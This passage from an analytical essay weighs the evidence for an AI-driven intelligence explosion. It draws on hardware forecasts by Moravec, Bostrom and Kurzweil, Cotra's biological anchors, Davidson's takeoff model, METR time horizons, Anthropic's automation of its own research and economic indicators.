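The writer Ramez Naam has applied the same idea to intelligence. If making a mind twice as intelligent is four times as hard, an AI twice as able as its designers could build one only √2, or about 1.4, times as able as those designers. That is about 70 per cent of the first AI's own level, so successive AIs would become less able.

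*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an online essay, replies that Naam assumes a fixed amount of computing power, whereas a capable AI could obtain more. It adds that proofs of difficulty usually concern perfect answers in the worst case, and most practical problems don't require a perfect answer or involve the worst case. For example, finding the shortest route through a large number of cities is very hard, yet programs have found a route through 1.9 million cities that is at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest possible. This answers Walsh better than it answers Naam, because nobody knows how hard it is to build a more intelligent mind.

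#### The burden of proof

Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives an example of how extrapolating from past growth can go wrong. In 1960, researchers fitted a hyperbolic curve to the growth of the world's population and calculated that the population would become infinite in 2026. The curve had described earlier growth well, but it stopped fitting when people began having fewer children.

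Thorstad argues against the idea that machines will become many times more intelligent than people through a long period of accelerating growth. He explicitly leaves aside weaker economic claims, which he thinks deserve serious consideration. Davidson's estimate of three years of progress in a single year is one of these weaker claims, so it could be right even if Thorstad is also right.

### Hardware overhang and jumps in the past

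A sudden change could also come from a hardware overhang, if a new method put computers that already exist to much better use.

Chan and colleagues estimate how large the effect might be for research. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and AI agents use about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a working day. At that rate, the computers could do the daily work of 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

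Those 20 million researchers would appear gradually if AI took over the work task by task. OpenAI also uses many of the same chips to serve customers, so it would have to choose between serving them and running AI researchers. Most of the new researchers might then have to wait to run experiments, for the reason given in Whitfill and Wu's second model.

In a study published in 2020, the research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 37 trends from the history of technology and measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. It found ten events that clearly put some measure more than 100 years ahead of its trend. One was the invention of nuclear weapons, which raised the energy released per kilogram of explosive by the equivalent of about 7,000 years of earlier progress. Another was a new material in 1987 that conducted electricity without resistance at a much higher temperature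 than any earlier material, a jump of about 140 years.

So large jumps do happen, but the study probably overstates how common they are, because the group examined many of its trends after people suggested they might contain one. The two examples came from a new source of energy and a new kind of material, neither of which resembles a gradual increase in computing power. In chess programs, where computing power mattered a great deal, AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018. It also found none in image recognition when Krizhevsky's network won the 2012 contest, although it had only two earlier contests from which to estimate the trend.

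It is hard to get years ahead of a fast trend. If training compute normally grows fivefold a year, a company would need 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, times as much compute to get ten years ahead. No plausible hardware overhang is that large. A new method could have the same effect without the extra compute, but it would have to be a far bigger advance than the transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

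A feedback loop could put software ten years ahead of its trend more gradually. In Chan and colleagues' example, nine doublings take 17 months instead of the 40 they would take at the old rate, which puts software about two years ahead. At ten times the old pace, it would then need nearly eleven more months to get ten years ahead. That would be extremely fast by historical standards, but people would have more than two years to see it happening.

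### AI research in 2026

The clearest sign that the software loop has started comes from Anthropic. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude leads, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. The figures are approximate because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. But the company has found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

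These findings are consistent. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Doubling the pace this way would require Claude to lead half of the work. In practice, Claude isn't instant, but it also helps people with the work they still lead.

Other figures point the same way, though most come from the companies or their staff. Technical workers surveyed by METR, which tests AI systems, thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's researchers estimated that it made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of progress. A more relevant test compared AI with human researchers at choosing the next step in a research project.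 Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025.

Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold figure to judge whether the loop could keep accelerating without more compute or people. They measured AI's ability on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities, where one extra point takes about 15 per cent more effective compute. They also assumed that 15 per cent more research effort eventually makes algorithms 15 per cent more efficient. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

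Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. If productivity rose fourfold over the same period, the gain per point was

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9 per cent.

At a return of 9 per cent per point, each round of improvement produces another a little over half its size. An outside improvement would end up having about 2.3 times its direct effect, and then the extra growth would stop. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. If the true gain was twofold, the return per point was only about 4 per cent.

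This is useful evidence that an explosion had not started, but it doesn't rule out one starting soon. The 9 per cent is an average, and the return has probably been rising. If half of the fourfold gain came with the last four points, for example, the recent return would be about 19 per cent, already above the threshold. The threshold also depends on the assumption about research effort. If that figure were 1.9, the highest of the central estimates Chan and colleagues use, instead of 1, the threshold would fall to about 8 per cent.

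Chan and colleagues agree that the gains have not reached the threshold and say that newer systems are probably approaching it. They cite an earlier version of Cunningham and colleagues' paper for this, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Chan and colleagues argue more broadly that AI companies are likely to automate most of AI research within a few years, and that governments should require them to report their progress. Such reports could provide much of the missing evidence. Nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI, although OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

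Even if AI did all the research, a shortage of compute could still hold back the software loop. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which a model's capability is the smaller of A (algorithms) and T (training compute), multiplied by T. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 10 × 10 = 100. Increasing A to a million changes nothing until the company gets more compute. Real algorithms aren't that dependent on scale, but Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that many of the most valuable ones help mainly in large training runs.

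If the software loop accelerates, the effects may at first be confined to work that a computer can check. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in such narrow abilities is more likely in the near term than a general one. Programming and mathematics could make years of progress in a few months, but people or machines would still have to collect the data to teach a robot to handle fragile objects.

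## Forecasts from computing power and how they have fared

Some forecasts of a singularity have already failed. I. J. Good thought in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would probably appear in the twentieth century, and *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1996 forecast by Yudkowsky that the singularity would occur in 2021. Forecasts based on trends in computing power are more informative because most of them specified the hardware as well as the date, and a forecaster can be right about one and wrong about the other.

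### Early forecasts and their results

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Most people at a 1992 workshop he described agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge gave no hardware figure of his own.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used two estimates of the brain's computing power. The lower, from Moravec, was 10¹⁴ operations a second. Bostrom calculated the upper, roughly 10¹⁷, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. He expected the fastest supercomputer to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed the lower figure in 2005 and its Summit passed the upper one in 2018, both within the periods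 he forecast.

Kurzweil expected human-level AI around 2029 and the singularity in 2045. He thought that 10¹⁶ calculations a second would be enough to imitate a human mind, and that $1,000 would buy that much computing power by around 2020.

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber extrapolated from the gaps between breakthroughs in computing. He counted about two centuries from the first mechanical calculator to Charles Babbage's programmable design, another century to the theory and first machines of the 1930s, and half a century to the World Wide Web in 1990. If each gap is half the previous one, the next breakthrough comes in 2015 and all the rest follow by 2040.

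| Forecast | Hardware | Capability | Date | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | At least equal to the brain | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Still open |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second in a supercomputer | Superintelligence | Hardware 2004–2024, capability possibly by 2033 | Hardware on time, capability open |
| Moravec, 1998 | 100 million MIPS for $1,000 | Computers good enough for humanlike robots | 2020s | Speed roughly reached, memory far short |
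| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ calculations a second for $1,000 | Human-level AI, then the singularity | Hardware about 2020, then 2029 and 2045 | Hardware late, capability open |
| Schmidhuber, 2006 | One brain by 2015, later all human brains combined | Ever faster revolutions | 2030–2040 | First hardware date met, the rest open |
| Moravec, 2008 | 20,000 MIPS | Person-sized robots for simple chores | 2010 | Hardware on time, robots missed |
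| Moravec, 2008 | 100 million MIPS in a home computer | Robots with human intellect | Hardware 2028–2038, robots 2040 | Still open |
| Altman, 2025 | None given | Robots that do real-world tasks | 2027 | Not yet due |

The hardware forecasts did well overall, but no forecast of humanlike intelligence has come true yet. Two of the later dates are also poorly supported. Schmidhuber's halving pattern depends on which events he counts. He treats the transistor and the microchip as incremental progress, and including them would break the pattern. He himself asks whether the pattern merely reflects how people remember the past. His hardware figures don't fit his dates either. If computers get a thousand times faster every decade and match one brain in 2015, they will match about 30 million brains in 2040 and won't match eight billion until about 2048.

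Altman's forecast is too vague to score. Robots already place sheet metal in a car factory, which is a real-world task. If he meant a robot that can do most household chores reliably, 2027 looks too early.

### What $1,000 buys now

Moravec chose a price of $1,000 because he thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than people. His target of 100 million MIPS is 100 trillion instructions a second, but there is no exact way to convert that into the FLOP/s of a modern AI chip. An instruction might add two numbers, fetch one from memory or decide what to do next, while a FLOP is always arithmetic. The result therefore depends heavily on the hardware:

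| What $1,000 buys | Operations a second | Share of Moravec's target, counting one FLOP as one instruction |
|---|---|---|
| A desktop processor of 2019, in general instructions | About 1 trillion | 1% |
| A graphics card of 2022, in 32-bit arithmetic | More than 50 trillion | Over 50% |
| A share of an average AI chip sold in late 2025, in 16-bit arithmetic | About 88 trillion | 88% |

The graphics-card figure comes from a chart by Steven Ponce. The AI-chip figure follows from Epoch AI's estimate that buyers got 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations a second per dollar. Multiplying by $1,000 and dividing by 16 bits gives 8.8 × 10¹³ operations a second. This figure covers only the chip, which costs tens of thousands of dollars.

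Grace (2015), a researcher at AI Impacts, used a formula fitted to real computers:

millions of FLOP/s = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89.

With this conversion, Moravec's target is only about 30 trillion FLOP/s, and both the graphics card and the share of an AI chip exceed it. So he was about right on speed, provided that simple arithmetic done in parallel is what a mind needs. But recent price rises count against his forecast. TweakTown reported Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card selling for 136 per cent above its list price across ten regions, because chip makers had diverted memory to AI.

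The forecast fails on memory. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections, or 100 terabytes. At $5 a gigabyte, a low price for fast memory in 2026, that would cost $500,000. One H100 has ten times the speed Moravec thought a brain needed, but less than a thousandth of the memory. Bostrom, too, expected speed to be the bottleneck. A mind might need far less memory than this, but if so, the brain is a poor guide to how much memory a mind needs, and perhaps to how much speed.

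Computing hardware is behind Kurzweil's forecast. If $1,000 buys 88 trillion operations a second and that figure grows 49 per cent a year, it will reach 10¹⁶ operations a second around 2037.

### Enough hardware, but no humanlike machine

Moravec's forecasts moved later over time. In 1974 he thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo Moon programme could assemble enough computing power in ten years. By the end of the 1970s, he expected a supercomputer to have it in about twenty. In the mid-1980s he gave up on a large project and forecast that a $10,000 computer would be powerful enough by 2020 or 2030. The dates moved partly because he chose to wait for cheaper machines instead of relying on more money, and partly because he raised his estimate of how much computing the brain does. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he called the step from the retina to the whole brain "a risky extrapolation".

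His forecasts in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008) are easier to check because he matched robots' abilities to specific computing speeds. He thought that by 2010, robots with 20,000 MIPS and the mental powers of a lizard might vacuum, dust and take out the rubbish. Desktop processors had well exceeded that speed by then, at least on a standard benchmark, but the robots didn't appear. Sixteen years later, Figure's humanoid still failed in nearly half of its trials in unfamiliar homes. This is the clearest case in the record of hardware reaching the speed a forecaster thought sufficient without producing the predicted ability.

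Moravec wrote that if computing power was not enough, people would find skills that robots couldn't match even with the power of a whole brain. Handling small objects seems to be one. He thought such a result would point to some fundamental ability that computers lack, but the shortage of data on touch is a simpler explanation.

Grace tested the idea more generally using the cost of computing. She estimated that in 2015, enough hardware to run a brain at Moravec's figure cost about $3 an hour, and that it had been cheaper than a $100-an-hour professional since about 2009. If hardware were nearly all that mattered, she wrote, "we would already be in the robot revolution." Enough hardware for Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶ cost about $1,000 an hour in 2015. Ten H100s, which have that speed, now cost about $8 an hour if their purchase price is spread over four years.

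Someone who thinks hardware is enough can reply that the brain does far more computation than either man supposed. A better reply is that they estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, not to train one. But Moravec also expected large computers at the factory to train the programs that ordinary robots would run, and suggested they might be 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer. Using his estimate for the brain, that would be 10¹⁷ operations a second. Companies now train models on clusters rated at about 10²⁰ operations a second.

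Bostrom was right about when the hardware would arrive but wrong about the method. He wrote that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well", and guessed that by about 2012 neuroscientists would know the brain's learning rules well enough to copy them. In 2012, the breakthrough came instead from backpropagation, which Krizhevsky's team used to train a 60-million-parameter network that won the ImageNet contest.

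### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model estimates when someone could afford the compute needed to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that would speed up economic growth about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains, she wrote the model for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know when human-level AI might arrive.

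The first step is to estimate how much compute the training would need with 2020 methods. Cotra used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The simplest is the computation a brain does while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that is

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP.

The other extreme is all the computation animals' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. The estimates in between are for training a neural network about as powerful as a brain. These get larger if the network has to act for a long time before it gets feedback on how well it did. Cotra weighted the anchors, which produced a wide range of possible requirements.

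The other steps estimate how the requirement falls and the budget grows. She assumed that:

- better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years
- a dollar buys about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and twice as much every two and a half years
- the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and its budget then doubles every two years until it reaches about 1 per cent of American output.

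Suppose the requirement is 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 methods. In 2025, a billion dollars buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithms have become four times as efficient, that is worth 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2020 terms, so effective compute still has to grow about six-million-fold, or by 22.6 doublings. Prices and algorithms each supply 0.4 doublings a year and spending supplies 0.5, so the wait is

22.6 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 17 years,

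which gives 2042. A requirement ten times as high adds only two or three years, or about four once spending reaches its limit. Cotra's central date was around 2050, because she gave substantial weight to much higher requirements.

#### Which inputs were wrong

In a 2026 retrospective, Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) credited Cotra with foreseeing the importance of scaling and the current boom in AI, but called a date in the 2050s no longer plausible. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains how much rested on steady growth in effective compute. Later measurements show that most of the inputs behind that growth were too cautious:

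| Input | Cotra's assumption | Later measurement | Her error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2–3 years | About 8 months | Too slow |
| Time for compute per dollar to double | 2.5 years | 1.7 years since 2023 | Too slow |
| Growth in the cost of the largest runs | Twofold every two years after 2025 | About 3.5-fold a year | Too slow |
| Cost of the largest run in 2025 | $1 billion | About $370 million worth of chips | Too high |
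| Compute of the largest run in 2025 | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Very small |

Her forecast of compute in 2025 was almost exactly right, partly because cheaper chips made up for a smaller budget. The biggest departure from her forecast was in algorithmic progress. Halving the compute needed every eight months gives a 180-fold gain in five years, whereas her assumption gives about a fourfold gain.

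In the example above, a 180-fold gain makes the largest run of 2025 worth about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2020 terms, which is still about 110,000-fold short of the requirement. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year and algorithms keep their measured pace, effective compute grows 14-fold a year and closes the gap around 2030. If compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, the gap closes around 2031. Better estimates of growth therefore bring the date forward by more than a decade without any change to the requirement. The figure for algorithms is the least certain, since Gundlach and colleagues found that many gains appear only in large training runs.

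*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues instead that the main error was in Cotra's estimate of the compute that AGI (artificial general intelligence) requires. It calls this estimate the hard part and says she got it "seriously wrong". It adds that Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* forecast, praised her model but substituted his own estimate of the requirement. Yudkowsky had objected to the anchors from the start, arguing that evolution and brains use computation so differently from an AI company that their totals are a poor guide to how much a machine needs.

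Yudkowsky's objection is sound, and the evidence so far supports it at the low end. Grok 4's training used about 500 times the compute of a human upbringing, and the model was not transformative. But nobody can say how wrong Cotra's overall estimate was until somebody builds transformative AI. On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky defends a weaker conclusion that doesn't depend on any one anchor. He argues that within a century, AI developers will probably go from having too little compute for a brain-sized model to having more than even cautious estimates require, though he notes that compute isn't the only factor.

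Other forecasters also underestimated progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. The institute's 2025 review counted both forecasts as misses because models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard that July.

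### Davidson's model of the transition

Cotra's model gives a date but not the speed of change around it. Tom Davidson extended it in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He defined the transition as the time between AI that could do 20 per cent of the cognitive tasks in the economy and AI that could do all of them. His central guess was that training the second would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first.

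The length of the transition depends on how fast effective compute grows. A 10,000-fold increase takes ten years at the growth rates in Cotra's model, about 2.5-fold a year, and three and a half years at 14-fold a year. Davidson then added feedback from AI to chip research, software research and investment, which gave a central estimate of about three years. He put the chance that the transition would take less than a year at roughly one in four.

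The size of the gap is mostly guesswork. At 14-fold growth a year, a 100-fold gap would take 21 months to close and a million-fold gap more than five years, before any feedback. Neither would be a jump from one month to the next. There is also no agreed way to tell when AI passes 20 per cent, since doing a task in a test is different from doing it in a real job.

### Three measures of AI progress

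METR gives the same tasks, mostly in software, to AI models and skilled people to measure the length of tasks that AI can complete. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by the time people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the time horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026.

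The trend has sped up, but it is still exponential growth rather than a jump. In METR's January table, the horizon doubled every 196 days over the full period since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months.

METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate a horizon, METR needs enough tasks the model often fails at. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, its horizon is beyond them, and a few successes or failures can shift the estimate by many hours. So the measure can't show whether progress sped up again after the spring of 2026.

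Epoch AI's Capabilities Index covers a wider range of abilities by combining scores from many tests. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI found that growth sped up by about 90 per cent after April 2024, to 14 or 15 points a year. The last 13 months fit that rate, so the trend looks steady. But each point takes 15 per cent more effective compute, so keeping up this pace means multiplying effective compute by about eight every year.

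ARC-AGI-3 comes closest of the three to showing a jump. The ARC Prize Foundation's test puts a model in small games without telling it the rules, and people can solve all of them. The best AI score was 0.5 per cent when the test appeared in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September with the foundation's standard software. On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing long inputs. Only the 62.7 per cent score is comparable with other companies' results, but the gap between the two scores shows how much a result depends on the software around the model.

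Percentages make the rise look more sudden than it was. Expressed as odds, the best score rose about 86-fold in the first four months and fourfold in the next six weeks, or roughly threefold a month in both periods. That is very fast but fairly steady. There are also no scores from before March, so we can't calculate how many years of progress at an earlier rate any jump would represent.

All three measures leave out physical work, so a model could reach the top of each without being able to pick up a cup.

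### Economic tests

If a singularity were near, it should eventually show up in economic statistics. The economist William Nordhaus proposed several tests for this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). His threshold was growth of 20 per cent a year, which doubles an economy in less than four years. At the world's present rate of about 3 per cent, doubling takes about 23 years.

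Nordhaus reasoned that growth would accelerate if cheap computers could easily replace labour. In that case, productivity growth should rise, owners of capital should receive a larger share of income, and computers and software should become a larger part of all capital. The prices of capital goods should also fall faster. Most of his indicators showed no sign of an approaching singularity. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were rising, as predicted, but slowly.

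Recent figures don't change the picture much. American output per hour has been growing by roughly 2 to 3 per cent a year, no faster than in the late 1990s. The share of business output going to American workers fell to about 54 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest in Bureau of Labor Statistics records going back to 1947. That fits Nordhaus's test, although the share had been falling since long before AI could replace many workers. Memory and graphics cards have become more expensive, which is the opposite of what he would expect.

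The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. At that pace, it would take almost ten years to reach 80 per cent. Large companies are ahead. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the proportion reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37 per cent.

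Research on software may help explain why the effects are small. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. Programmers still have to test and review the code, and downloads depend on whether people want the product.

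These tests are better at ruling out a singularity that has already happened than one that is a few years away. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, so early productivity statistics would not have revealed the motors' potential. AI progress could also be accelerating inside a few companies well before it affected national output.

### Present forecasts

Current forecasts of general AI range from 2028 to the next century. Part of the reason is that people are forecasting different things.

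Metaculus, a website that combines users' predictions, has two well-known questions. The one on "weakly general" AI requires a single system to pass a few fixed tests, including a university entrance exam and a video game. The one on the "first general AI system" also requires it to assemble a complicated model car from instructions and persuade judges in a two-hour conversation that it is human. The Forecasting Research Institute asks about AI that outperforms at least nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and separately when they could fully automate every occupation.

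| Source | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | AI better than top professionals in all non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
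| AI Impacts, 2023 | Full automation of every occupation | 2116 |

Forecasts can depend more on how a question is worded than on what it asks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every job, yet the AI Impacts survey's dates for the two are 69 years apart. The answers are also unstable, since the date for tasks was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey.

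Different definitions of AGI can't explain the whole gap between the Metaculus and Forecasting Research Institute forecasts. The institute's definition sets a higher standard of professional work but leaves out physical skills, whereas the later Metaculus question includes one. The institute's dates are 15 to 18 years later than those on Metaculus, and they apply only if AGI arrives before 2100. Its experts gave AGI about an 80 per cent chance of arriving by then, so a conditional date of 2050 means roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. The two groups evidently also disagree about the pace of progress. The institute has acknowledged that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating that pace.

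The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, relies more directly on trends. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that METR's time horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, it would grow from 12 hours in February 2026 to a working year of 2,000 hours in the second half of 2028. Even then, AI would succeed in only half of its attempts at clearly defined software tasks of that length. The gap between that and outperforming professionals in every field explains some of the disagreement with slower forecasts.

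### Fitting S-shaped curves

Jin and colleagues reach a much more sceptical conclusion by a different method. They argue that AI develops in waves, each of which follows an S-shaped or logistic curve:

L = A ÷ (1 + e^(−(t − M)/W)).

Here A is the ceiling, M is the year of fastest growth and W determines how gradual the curve is. Growth looks almost exponential at first, is fastest when L reaches half of A, and then slows. Jin and colleagues added three such curves together and fitted them to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. They found that the current wave grew fastest around mid-2024 and would level off between 2035 and 2040 unless researchers made a fundamental breakthrough. Counts of AI research papers gave similar dates.

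The main weakness of counting models is that GPT-4 adds no more to the total than a much less capable system does. If companies released half as many models but each was ten times as useful, the curve would show a slowdown. Counting papers has the same problem.

The fit doesn't establish a ceiling either. The data stop before the estimated midpoint, and the height of a logistic curve is hard to estimate from its early part. With W at 4.33 years, doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint three years later leaves the early part almost unchanged. Jin and colleagues also tested a formula best known from research on financial bubbles, in which growth speeds up towards a critical date. For the total number of systems, this formula and the three waves fitted almost equally well, scoring 168.9 and 168.6 respectively, where lower is better. The waves fitted much better for academic systems alone,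 but the fits to the total don't show whether growth is about to level off or is still accelerating.

Their forecast can be checked later. According to the fitted curve, growth in the current wave should be 7 per cent below its peak by October 2026, too small a change to detect in such data, and about a third below by 2030.
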